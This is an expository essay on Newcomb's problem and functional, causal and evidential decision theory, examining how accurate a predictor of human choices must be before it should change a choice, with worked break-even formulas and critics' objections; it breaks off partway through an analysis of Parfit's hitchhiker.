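# Decision theory when others predict your choice, and how predictable human choices are

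## What the theories ask of a predictor

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. Usually her circumstances don't depend on anyone's expectation of what she will choose. The chance of rain, for example, is the same whether or not she packs an umbrella. Sometimes, though, she faces a predictor, which is a person or thing that forms an expectation of what she will do and acts on it before she chooses. A lender makes a loan because he expects the borrower to repay it, and a chess player sets a trap because she expects her opponent to take the pawn.

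Philosophers have argued since 1969 about whether an agent should let a prediction of her choice influence that choice when it is too late to change the prediction. Proponents of three closely related theories (timeless, updateless and functional decision theory) think she should. These theories differ from older ones mainly when choices can be predicted, so how much they matter for humans depends on how well anyone can predict a person, how accurate a prediction has to be before it should alter a choice, and whether the physics of the brain limits prediction.

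### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to two-box. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents.

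Versions of Newcomb's problem differ in how accurate the predictor is. Nozick required only near certainty. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes a predictor that has made no errors in a thousand games. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the accuracy at 99%, which is the easiest version to calculate with.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that an agent would be most glad to learn she had done. Here it recommends one-boxing. Given that she one-boxes, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, and she can expect $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, it is only 1% likely to be full, and she can expect $11,000.

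Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects are best. The agent cannot affect what is in the box, so she gives some probability p to its being full and holds p fixed while she compares her two acts. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more. Since this holds for every value of p, she takes both boxes. Philosophers call this a dominance argument because two-boxing leaves her better off whether the box is full or empty. The predictor can follow the same argument and foresee her choice, so she usually gets only $1,000. Her calculation doesn't use the predictor's accuracy, so she would two-box whether the predictor was perfect or guessed by flipping a coin.

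Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends the best output for an agent's decision procedure, counting everything that depends on that output, including predictions. The procedure is the set of rules that turns the agent's beliefs and goals into an act. A predictor who is right 99% of the time presumably has some representation of that procedure. The FDT agent therefore reasons that if her procedure outputs "one-box", the predictor's representation very probably did too. She compares an expected $990,000 from one-boxing with $11,000 from two-boxing, the same figures the EDT agent uses, and takes one box.

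Professional philosophers remain split. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one. Two-boxers accept that one-boxers get rich, but reply that the game rewards irrationality. The critical essay *On Functional Decision Theory* makes this argument about a variant where both boxes are transparent. It holds that taking both is rational there, although almost everyone who takes only one ends up with a million. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards the act she expects, however the agent reasons, so any agent who predictably takes one box will get the money. Measuring how predictable people are could not settle this disagreement, because both sides are willing to assume a predictor who almost never errs.

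### The smoking lesion

FDT and EDT agree on Newcomb's problem but disagree on a second case. In an imaginary world where smoking does not cause lung cancer, an arterial lesion makes its carriers love smoking and, 99% of the time, also gives them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. She must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion.

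The structure looks the same as Newcomb's. A background factor that her act cannot affect determines whether she gets the million, and she chooses whether to take a sure thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares reuse the EDT agent's probability table from Newcomb's problem and change only the labels. Standard EDT recommends refraining because smoking would be very bad news, while CDT recommends smoking because it does no harm.

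An FDT agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. Newcomb's predictor formed an expectation by modelling the agent's decision procedure, so if the procedure had a different output, the expectation would very likely have been different too. The agent's deliberation doesn't change the chance of cancer, because the lesion doesn't depend on a model of that procedure.

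An argument that goes back to Yudkowsky shows that the two cases differ even by causal standards. If a CDT agent could make binding promises in advance, she would promise to take a single box, provided the predictor had not yet looked at her, because the promise would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would not promise to give up smoking, because that would do nothing for her health. Yudkowsky used chewing gum instead of smoking so that readers' knowledge of real cigarettes would not interfere. In his version, gum lowers the death rate from throat abscesses from 99% to 89% among carriers of a certain gene, and from 11% to 8% among everyone else, but the carriers are the ones who like to chew it.

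Still, the smoking lesion is a rather weak objection to EDT. Some defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence: an agent who notices her own craving already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds no more. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the problem is "badly confused", because it needs an agent who is unsure of her own desires, and because the correlation would disappear in a population of EDT agents, none of whom would smoke. They include it for its place in the history of the subject, but suggest that philosophers drop it.

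In their preferred case against EDT, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out the truth and drafts a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is clean and the agent will pay on reading the letter, or the house has termites and the agent will refuse. If the letter arrives, paying would mean that the house is clean, so the EDT agent pays. The tickle defence cannot help her, because she pays even with perfect knowledge of her own mind. CDT and FDT agents both refuse, because the prediction affects whether the letter is sent, but neither the prediction nor the payment affects whether the house has termites. CDT and FDT can therefore agree on what to do even when an accurate predictor is present.

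### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the agent's procedure and the predictor's model subjunctive dependence. Two things depend subjunctively on a function when both compute it, or when one computes it and the other represents it well enough to give the same answers. They give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. An observer who sees one show 7336 can be fairly sure the other will too, although no signal passes between them.

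Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays. Her note depends on the display causally, and therefore also subjunctively, because Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are merely correlated, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if she had bought a green one. In the smoking lesion problem, cancer is likewise merely correlated with smoking, at least as far as the agent's deliberation is concerned.

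Yudkowsky argues that ordinary causation doesn't fully explain why the calculators agree, even though both presumably came from factories that built them to add correctly. In his example, one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected every physical detail of both but has not done the multiplication, and knows only that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. She gives each number a 50% chance of appearing on each screen. If she treated the screens as independent, she would give a 25% chance to Mongolia showing 669186 and Neptune showing 669168, but she gives that practically none. If a shared physical origin explained the whole correlation, full knowledge of the two machines should have made the screens independent for her, as it would for a pair of dice. The remaining correlation comes from her not knowing the answer to the calculation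 that both machines are doing.

The formal difference between the three theories is small. Write V for the value of the outcome and E for its expectation. Each theory recommends the act a that makes one of these quantities largest:

- EDT: E(V | Act = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a))
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The bar in the EDT line means "given that". The operator do(…), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting a variable to a chosen value, recomputing everything downstream of it, and leaving the rest unchanged. A CDT agent sets the variable for her physical act, and the predictor's earlier expectation is not downstream of that. An FDT agent sets the variable for her procedure's output, given her beliefs P, her map G of what depends on what, and her observations x. On that map, both her act and the predictor's expectation are downstream of the output.

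Everything then depends on the map, and nobody has a general method for drawing it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Part of the difficulty is logical. If a procedure in fact outputs "one-box", then imagining that it outputs "two-box" on the same input means imagining something impossible, such as 6288 + 1048 having a different sum. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another statement of the theory, adds that a full account would also need a notion of similarity between algorithms. That gap matters more for human cases, because no friend or psychologist runs a copy of anybody's brain. It is disputed whether a shrewd hunch about a person represents her procedure or merely correlates with it.

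### From timeless to functional

These theories began in discussions on the web forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), which he wrote up in 2010, added to ordinary causal diagrams a node for the abstract computation that yields the agent's decision, so that everything running the same computation changes together. Before that write-up appeared, Wei Dai posted his own synthesis, which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) added the proposal that an agent should choose the output of her own source code by its logical consequences, without first ruling out the possibilities that her observations exclude. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a later form, in which the agent chooses a whole mapping from possible observations to acts before she has observed anything. FDT then added a single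 rule modelled on CDT's, with subjunctive dependence replacing causal dependence.

One of Dai's examples shows how updating relates to prediction. A predictor tosses a coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent who sees heads and updates on it has nothing to gain by paying. Dai's agent still takes the tails branch into account and pays, provided that paying on heads makes the predictor sufficiently more likely to predict payment. To determine whether it does, the agent has to examine how the predictor works and estimate how accurate her predictions are, a requirement already present in the earliest published form of the theory.

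### When the predictor is poor, or absent

FDT makes no assumption about how predictable anyone is, so it can still apply to real people even if they are much less predictable than the agents in these stories. Yudkowsky and Soares show that when an agent's act is correlated with other things only because it causes them, the three expectations above are equal, and EDT, CDT and FDT recommend the same act. For example, under all three theories, someone choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill on an empty street, with nobody predicting her choice, should take the $100.

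Human prediction probably falls somewhere between the empty street and the 99% predictor. If the predictor's model is imperfect, or the agent is not deterministic, the link between prediction and act is, in their words, "weakened, but not eliminated". In the calculator example, a cosmic ray may strike a circuit, or the observer may misread a screen, but one display is still good evidence about the other.

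How accurate the predictor must be depends on the stakes. In another of their cases, a blackmailer can start a program that will do an agent $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only if the agent is predicted to pay. An FDT agent who refuses will therefore face the threat only when the blackmailer mispredicts her choice. If that happens 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 in expectation, which is less than $1,000, so she refuses. At any error rate above 0.1%, she pays. Newcomb's problem allows a much higher error rate because it offers a very large prize to agents who are predicted to take only one box.

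A predictor also doesn't need to copy the agent neuron by neuron. Yudkowsky compares the task to the young Gauss finding the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time. He imagines a predictor who simulates a man called Andy in a million rooms with differently coloured walls and finds that 999 Andys in every 1,000 take one box. The predictor concludes that the real Andy, in a green room, will also take one box, because Andy doesn't base his decision on the colour of the wall. Yudkowsky allows that disturbing a few neurons might be enough to change Andy's choice, in which case the simulations might split 70 to 30. But he doubts that most people facing Newcomb's problem are like this, because they tend to have strong opinions about it. He suggests that a philosopher who argues that tiny disturbances could change the choice is probably opinionated enough to be easy to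 predict.

This is only a reasonable guess, since Yudkowsky reports no data. He says he would be sceptical, though open to persuasion, if told that a human could talk to someone for an hour and then predict their choice of boxes with 90% accuracy. The argument from strong opinions also doesn't apply to people who are torn, and people are torn over many of the choices worth predicting.

His formal treatment is less developed here as well. For a fallible predictor, he draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the predictor's simulation and assigns it a probability, a step he describes as somewhat ad hoc. He claims that TDT's advice still holds when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. This leaves open whether it holds at intermediate probabilities, where many human predictors fall.

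If nobody could predict a human choice better than by guessing, and no two people reasoned enough alike for one's choice to be evidence about the other's, FDT would give people the same advice as CDT. The claim that FDT agents end up richer would then not apply to people. This would narrow the theory's application without refuting it, because it would still apply to other kinds of agent. Dai wrote for an AI with access to its own source code, and anyone who has a copy of a program can run it in advance to see what it will choose.

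### Three senses of "predictable"

"Predictable" can mean several things, so it isn't obvious what a discovery that human choices are predictable would have to show. It can mean that the complete earlier state of the world, together with the laws of nature, leaves only one choice possible. It can mean that someone could give odds on choices that would hold up over many cases. Or it can mean that some physical device, or a human brain, could in practice get the data it needs and forecast the choice before it is made.

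An ordinary coin toss may be determined but still unpredictable in practice for nearly everybody. Yudkowsky remarks that a nearby physicist with sufficiently advanced software might be able to compute how the coin will land, while everyone else in the room can only give each side a 50% chance. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses a coin whose outcome a perfect predictor can foresee, although the agent who flips it can detect no pattern beyond how often it lands heads.

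A predictor can have good odds of being right even when nothing in the past settles the outcome. If a truly random coin has a 99% bias towards heads, a person who calls heads every time will be right 99 times in 100. Accurate odds for a group, however, may not help much with individuals. The survey figures of 39.0% and 31.2% may be a sound guide to how philosophers as a group will answer, but they are very little help in predicting the next philosopher's answer.

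In practice, predicting a choice may not require physics. Yudkowsky asks whether a starving person in the desert will accept a glass of water and a steak. Anyone can predict the answer correctly without a brain scan, and the prediction would be just as accurate if determinism were false.

Newcomb's predictor has to succeed in practice, with a forecast that comes in time and varies with what the agent's procedure would output. Whether the brain is deterministic does not settle whether such a forecast is possible. The two usual arguments from physics against predictability therefore concern different senses of "predictable". Chaos, the exponential growth of small differences, can prevent prediction in practice even if the past determines everything. Quantum noise means that the past does not fully determine what happens, but outcomes still have probabilities. To rule out probabilistic prediction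 as well, a critic would have to argue that some human choices have no reliable probabilities at all.

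## Newcomb's problem with a predictor who makes mistakes

People who predict other people's choices are usually wrong far more often than once in a hundred tries. With the usual prizes in Newcomb's problem, one-boxing still has the higher expected payoff when the predictor does barely better than a coin toss, though the share of her predictions that come true is not a careful enough measure of "better".

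### The break-even point

Write M for the prize that the opaque box may hold and k for the sure sum in the transparent one. Suppose the predictor has the same chance q of being right about an agent who will one-box as about an agent who will two-box. One-boxers then find the opaque box full with probability q. Two-boxers find it full only when the predictor has erred, which has probability 1 − q. The expected payoffs are:

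- one-boxing: qM
- two-boxing: (1 − q)M + k

One-boxing therefore pays more when

q > 1/2 + k/(2M).

With prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, the break-even accuracy is 50.05%, where taking one box and taking both have the same expected value of $500,500. An EDT agent switches from two boxes to one at that point, while a CDT agent takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

The threshold is so low only because the big prize is a thousand times the small one. It rises as M falls:

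| Prize in the opaque box (with $1,000 in the other) | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | above 50.05% |
| $100,000 | above 50.5% |
| $12,500 | above 54% |
| $5,000 | above 60% |
| $2,000 | above 75% |
| $1,000 | no accuracy is enough |

So a predictor who is right 60% of the time gives an agent a reason to one-box only if M is more than 5k, and one who is right 54% of the time only if M is more than 12.5k. Critics and defenders don't always use the same prizes. The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) puts $2,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other, so one-boxing requires a much more accurate predictor than it does with Nozick's amounts.

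Yudkowsky and Soares use the dollar amounts to stand for how much the agent values each outcome. A real person probably doesn't value a million dollars a thousand times as much as a thousand dollars. If she values it a hundred times as much, her break-even point is 50.5%, which is still very low.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill remarks that anyone who predicts better than chance can create a Newcomb problem. The formula gives the same result, but a weak predictor has to offer a large prize. At 51% accuracy, M must be more than 50 times k.

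### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

All this assumed that the predictor errs equally often about one-boxers and two-boxers. Without that assumption, a predictor's overall accuracy can be far above 50.05% and still give nobody a reason to one-box. Suppose 70% of people one-box, and a predictor says "one-box" about everybody. She is right 70% of the time, but she fills the box for everybody, so one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000.

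The agent needs to know whether the predictor treats the two kinds of people differently. Let a be the chance that she expects one-boxing from someone who will one-box, and b the chance that she expects it from someone who will two-box. One-boxing is worth aM and two-boxing is worth bM + k, so one-boxing pays more when

a − b > k/M.

The difference a − b is the predictor's discrimination. With the standard prizes, it must exceed 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. The lazy predictor has a = b = 1, so her discrimination is zero. Any predictor's discrimination is also zero for an agent who decides by tossing a coin whose outcome can't be foreseen. When the two error rates are equal, discrimination is 2q − 1 and the condition reduces to the earlier formula.

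A predictor can be wrong more often than right and still give people a reason to one-box. Suppose that, in the same population, she predicts one-boxing for only 30% of one-boxers and 10% of two-boxers. She is right 48% of the time, yet one-boxers can expect $300,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Any reported accuracy for predictions of human choices therefore means little unless we know how accurate it would have been to always guess the more common choice.

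Discrimination also depends on what the agent already knows about herself. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) imagines a player, Alice, and a predictor who has all of Alice's data and more. The predictor uses these data to calculate the probability ω that Alice will one-box, then fills the box with probability ω. Hoang proves that Alice should expect more from two-boxing if she thinks the extra data add no information about her choice, and more from one-boxing if she thinks they make the predictor nearly omniscient.

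Between these extremes, a little algebra on Hoang's set-up gives the discrimination as

Var(ω) / (p(1 − p)),

where p is Alice's own probability that she will one-box and Var(ω) is the variance she expects in the predictor's answer. This is the share of Alice's uncertainty about her choice that the extra data remove. Say Alice gives herself a 50% chance of one-boxing and thinks the data will move the predictor to either 60% or 40%, with equal chances. Then discrimination is 0.01/0.25, or 0.04, and one-boxing pays if M is more than 25k. On this account a predictor matters only if she knows something about the choice that the agent doesn't. Hoang finds that quite realistic, since people know little about how they make decisions, and large institutions hire outside auditors to find out how they make theirs.

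One of MacAskill's examples illustrates the point, though he uses it for something else. Suppose Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and the predictor goes only by nationality. Across both nations, the predictions discriminate between one-boxers and two-boxers. But a Scot who knows her nationality and how the predictor works can be sure that the opaque box is full whatever she does. Among people who share her knowledge, the predictions don't discriminate at all, so even under EDT she should take both boxes.

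### How FDT represents the predictor's errors

Yudkowsky and Soares analyze the fallible predictor using three imaginary agents: Eve, who follows EDT; Carl, who follows CDT; and Fiona, who follows FDT. In Eve's model, her predisposition matches her act, and the prediction matches her predisposition unless a separate random variable comes out "inaccurate", which happens 1% of the time and reverses the prediction. The model assumes this error is equally likely for one-boxers and two-boxers. Yudkowsky and Soares add that their results still hold with more noise, for instance if predisposition and act match only most of the time.

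Carl uses the same numbers but, as before, holds the chance of a full box fixed. In Fiona's model, her decision procedure takes the place that the predisposition has in Eve's, and she doesn't change the faulty switch when she varies the procedure's output. Her expected payoffs match Eve's, so if the predictor became less accurate, both would start two-boxing at the same break-even point.

Eve's calculation, however, works only if she has some doubt about what she will do. If she is already certain that she will two-box, she gives one-boxing probability zero, so she can't calculate an expected payoff conditional on it, and she two-boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Eve could do anything if her beliefs about herself were extreme enough. Fiona doesn't have this problem, because she evaluates each option by imagining that her decision procedure had chosen it, instead of updating on evidence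 about herself. In the scenario where it chooses to two-box, the box is probably empty. She can therefore be nearly certain that she will one-box, and 99% sure that the million is there, without deciding to take the extra thousand.

Eve and Fiona also need different evidence. Eve can estimate a and b from a record of past games between the predictor and people like her. Fiona has to know how much the prediction depends on her procedure's output, which the record may overstate. Suppose the record shows a discrimination of 0.2, nearly all of it because the predictor checks birth certificates. On the usual reading of FDT, Fiona should count only the remainder. With the standard prizes, a remainder of 0.002 would be enough for her to one-box. If the opaque box could hold only $12,500, she would need 0.08 to one-box, so she would take both boxes. Eve would still one-box if she knew the record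 but didn't know that the predictor checks birth certificates.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that Fiona is imagining the right scenario. Take the version with transparent boxes, and suppose the agent can see that the box for the million is empty. Nothing she does can affect it, and the predictor has been wrong before. Schwarz thinks it is natural in English to say that if she took only that box, she would get an empty box. He grants that people can also reason backwards, from the act to what the predictor must have foreseen, and say that she would get a million. But that reading comes naturally only when the predictor is extremely reliable. If Schwarz is right, then as the predictor's accuracy falls, the intuition in favour of one-boxing should fade long before Fiona's expected payoffs favour two-boxing. At 60% accuracy in the ordinary game, she expects $600,000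 from one box and $401,000 from two, yet it sounds rather odd to say that the million would have been there if she had left the thousand.

### Models and mere correlations

The birth certificates raise the question of whether the predictor has to represent the agent's reasoning or whether any correlation is enough. Critics have pressed FDT hardest on this question.

MacAskill notes that the predictor could succeed without anything like a model, for instance by going by the agent's nationality or past behaviour. She might even paint the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour, knowing that the agent will struggle to leave it behind. On the most natural reading, FDT treats all of these as mere statistical correlations and recommends two-boxing. Since most ways of predicting people are like this, MacAskill concludes that FDT would two-box in most Newcomb problems, even though the appeal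 of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory. Abram Demski suggested to him that a defender could accept this. MacAskill replies that the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor got her answer.

Nationality is a weak example for separating the three theories, since an agent who knows her own nationality and the predictor's method should two-box on all of them. A gene is a better example if the agent can't tell whether she carries it. EDT then recommends one-boxing (tickle defence aside), while FDT recommends two-boxing however strong the correlation.

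MacAskill's more serious objection is that FDT needs a sharp line between predictors and other physical processes, and there isn't one. He starts with a physical process, like the lesion in the smoking case, that tends both to make people one-box and to put money in their opaque boxes. FDT says to two-box. Suppose instead that another agent sees that the process will make someone one-box, and fills the box for that reason. FDT presumably now says to one-box, but MacAskill questions why the agent's involvement should matter so much. There are also many cases in between. The agent might only half understand what she is doing, or not understand it at all. Or the process itself could be made gradually more complicated until it amounted to a predictor. Somewhere along the way, a tiny physical change would have to reverse FDT's advice.

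A defender of FDT could say that dependence comes in degrees. Each step would then raise a − b slightly, and FDT's advice would change when the difference passed k/M. That would be no stranger than an EDT agent changing her choice when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. But the defender would need a measure of how far a prediction depends on a procedure, and that measure should not be the correlation between them, because FDT would then become a version of EDT.

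Bentham's Bulldog argues that real predictors don't simulate anyone exactly but run some other algorithm whose answers tend to match the person's. FDT's advice therefore depends on what that other algorithm would have output in the impossible world where the agent's own algorithm gave a different answer, and he sees no fact of the matter about this. He concludes that FDT gives no advice unless the simulation is exact.

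The obvious repair is for the agent to ask what she would expect to win if she learned that her algorithm one-boxes. But then every correlation counts again. Learning that her algorithm one-boxes would also make her think it likelier that she has the lucky gene, so under the repaired theory she one-boxes when the prediction comes from a gene test and gives up smoking in the lesion case. FDT was designed to avoid both results. She could instead count only correlations with other algorithms. Bentham's Bulldog replies with a version of the lesion case in which an algorithm checks for the lesion and, if it finds one, damages her health and makes her likelier to smoke. Her choice is now correlated with an algorithm's output, so she gives up smoking again.

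Schwarz adds that the impossible world is itself a problem, because anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that the box is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. He wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares didn't have the agent suppose something possible instead, such as that she is the kind of person who takes one box.

Another of Schwarz's cases shows that dependence doesn't require a predictor either. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells him to have children, and he ends up worse off than a CDT agent in his position.

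### A defence from 2026

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) replies to MacAskill, Schwarz and Bentham's Bulldog, and makes some concessions. It drops impossible worlds and doesn't try to define when two algorithms are the same. Instead, the agent looks for an "exploitable isomorphism". An isomorphism here is a relabelling under which two processes give matching outputs for matching inputs, and it is exploitable if the agent can gain by acting on it. If she finds none, she follows CDT.

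This deals fairly well with another of MacAskill's objections. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. Whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means abroad, so he concludes that no real fact determines which algorithm a physical object runs. By the same reasoning, some part of the US economy might happen to match an agent's procedure, and FDT would tell her that her choice of boxes affects it. The pragmatic version requires only that one calculator's display predicts the other's once somebody relabels the signs. Nobody has proposed a relabelling of the economy that an agent could use.

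The pragmatic agent two-boxes against a gene test that is 99.9% reliable and hopes she has the right gene. She also two-boxes against a predictor who bases the prediction on her nationality, but one-boxes against a predictor who simulates her. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she one-boxes there and two-boxes in reality. So the advice changes more than once as the predictor and the agent improve. *Pragmatic FDT* accepts MacAskill's sharp switch and holds that it occurs where a usable relabelling appears or disappears. It also concedes that finding a usable relabelling takes human judgment, so the theory is not a full algorithm.

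Its verdict on a perceptive human predictor is more surprising. It grants that the agent's reasoning and the prediction are really connected, but says that gut instinct is limited, so the agent should usually two-box and the predictor will usually foresee it. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic, because with the standard prizes a discrimination of just over 0.001 is enough to favor one-boxing, and a perceptive person could surely manage that. The verdict makes sense if the predictor's hunch responds to the agent's manner beforehand and not to her final choice, because an agent who could look like a one-boxer and then take both boxes would do best. How far people can separate their manner from their choice is an empirical question, and even FDT's defenders disagree about what to assume. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson claims that a reliable predictor must contain a copy of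 the agent, but even if that is true, it would settle only the cases where the predictor is most reliable.

### When the agent can see the mistake

In MacAskill's best-known case, an agent who follows FDT knows that the predictor has made a mistake about her. The agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but the predictor put a bomb in it if she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times, and she has left a note saying that she predicted "right" and planted the bomb. FDT recommends taking the left-hand box and burning to death, because an agent whose decision procedure outputs "left" almost never faces a bomb and saves $100. CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. MacAskill thinks no acceptable theory can recommend an option that the agent knows for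 certain is worse.

*Pragmatic FDT* compares the agent to a company that never pays ransoms. Hackers can usually predict this and leave the company alone, but occasionally one wrongly expects it to pay, and the company loses its data. Critics of FDT judge the decision in that unlucky case, while defenders judge the policy across all cases. The essay expresses doubt that the word "rational" can settle who is right.

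As in the blackmail case, FDT's advice depends on the predictor's error rate. FDT recommends the left-hand box only if she values her life at less than about $100 divided by the error rate. That threshold is a hundred trillion trillion dollars if the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion predictions, but it falls to $10,000 at an error rate of 1%, where FDT would recommend that almost anyone pay the $100. The bomb case is a serious objection to FDT as a theory of rationality, but FDT and its critics give the same advice when the predictor errs as often as people do.

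### Does the problem need a supernatural predictor?

Some philosophers dismiss Newcomb's problem instead of trying to solve it. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, argues that the predictor's powers are supernatural and that the agent has no right choice. An ordinary predictor could examine the agent's brain only before the decision, and the agent might change her mind afterwards. The problem rules this out, because a reliable predictor would have foreseen the change. In Slezak's view, the only relevant brain state is the one at the moment of decision, and that state could not affect an earlier prediction without backward causation.

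He then compares the problem to the liar paradox, the sentence that asserts its own falsehood. Suppose the agent chooses the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts, and the predictor predicts whatever the agent chooses. Then the agent chooses the opposite of whatever she chooses, which is impossible.

Both arguments need a predictor who never errs, but in Slezak's own statement of the problem, the predictor is right 95% of the time. Such a predictor can base her predictions on earlier brain states, and she will be wrong about people who unexpectedly change their minds. The contradiction also disappears, since the prediction and the choice sometimes differ. In any case, Newcomb's agent can't see the prediction, so she can't set out to defy it, and she has no reason to want to, because she wants the money.

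Slezak then describes how to build such a predictor. Electrodes on the scalp can detect a "readiness potential", electrical activity that begins around 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding. He would connect the electrodes to a computer that either puts the million in the box or leaves it empty within that interval. Experiments would have to show whether the signal reveals which option a person is about to choose, but the device involves nothing supernatural, and it would need to be only slightly more accurate than chance to reach the break-even point.

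### Is the problem under-specified?

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, have a different complaint. They argue that the problem runs two games together. Call the agent's choice y and the prediction g. There are two ways to break down the joint probability of both:

- P(g | y) × P(y). The predictor controls how her prediction varies with the choice, and the agent controls P(y).
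- P(y | g) × P(g). The predictor controls P(g), and the agent controls her choice, which she makes independently of the prediction.

Wolpert and Benford describe two players, Fearful, who assumes the first breakdown and should one-box, and Realist, who assumes the second and should two-box. Each is right about his own game, but Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can freely play both. Suppose the predictor is right about each choice with probability α, where α is more than 1/2, and the choice is independent of the prediction. If the agent has some chance of doing each act, independence requires α/(1 − α) to equal (1 − α)/α, which is true only when α is 1/2. So the agent can't mix the two acts as she pleases, although Realist assumes she can. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the question is "not properly posed" and that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant.

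The two games conflict at any predictor accuracy above 1/2, but the exact accuracy still matters to Fearful. At 50.04%, he can expect $500,400 from taking one box and $500,600 from taking two, so he should agree with Realist and take both.

The proof is also consistent with the usual story. An agent who is certain to two-box fits both descriptions. Her choice doesn't vary with the prediction, because it doesn't vary at all, and the predictor can still be right about her 99% of the time. The open question is how she should evaluate one-boxing, which she isn't going to do. EDT, CDT and FDT disagree about this, and asking her to say which game she is in only restates their disagreement.

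*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, quotes a correspondent who takes a friendlier view of the same gap. The correspondent agrees such problems need more detail, expects game theorists to get the right answer once they have it, and suggests FDT may be a way of supplying it.

Wolpert and Benford also observe that their analysis doesn't depend on the order of events. The predictor could make her "prediction" after the choice, or even watch the agent choose. Realist would then have to believe that he could hide his choice from someone who was watching him make it. This makes his assumption seem absurd if the prediction responds to the choice itself, or to a good model of it. If the predictor only looks up the agent's birthplace, the assumption is sensible, because she would write down the same answer before or after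 the choice, whatever it was. The standard statement of the problem leaves out how the predictor gets her answer. A predictor who is right 99% of the time could be using a simulation or a genetic test, and an FDT agent would take one box with the simulation and two with the genetic test.

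## Parfit's hitchhiker: one person reading another

In a case that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, the predictor is an ordinary person who listens to a promise and decides whether to believe it. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver stops and offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares count being left to die as a loss of $1,000,000. Should the agent pay when she reaches the city?

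A CDT agent refuses to pay, because she is already safe and would gain nothing by paying. An EDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but here she refuses too. She already knows that the driver has rescued her, so paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. Both agents can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay. The driver can tell that a promise from either would be a lie, and leaves them there.

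An FDT agent pays. She asks what would follow if her decision procedure output "refuse" on reaching the city, and concludes that the driver would very probably have caught her lying. Someone who will pay can expect 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010, while someone who will refuse can expect $10,000. CDT and EDT agents would gladly sign a binding contract in the desert if they could, and an FDT agent behaves as though she had signed one. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the problem is equivalent to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the FDT agent leaves $1,000 behind even though she can see the million.

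Detecting lies is not quite the same as predicting behavior, however. A hitchhiker who sincerely means to pay and then talks herself out of it at the cash machine hasn't lied. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this case by assuming that the agents know what they will do. Real people often don't, so a real driver would have to judge whether the hitchhiker will actually pay, as well as whether she is honest.

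### How good the driver has to be

Write B for the benefit of being rescued and c for the cost of keeping the promise. Suppose the driver has the same chance q of being right about someone who will pay as about someone who won't. The expected payoffs are:

- paying: q(B − c)
- refusing: (1 − q)B

Paying is therefore better when

q > B/(2B − c).

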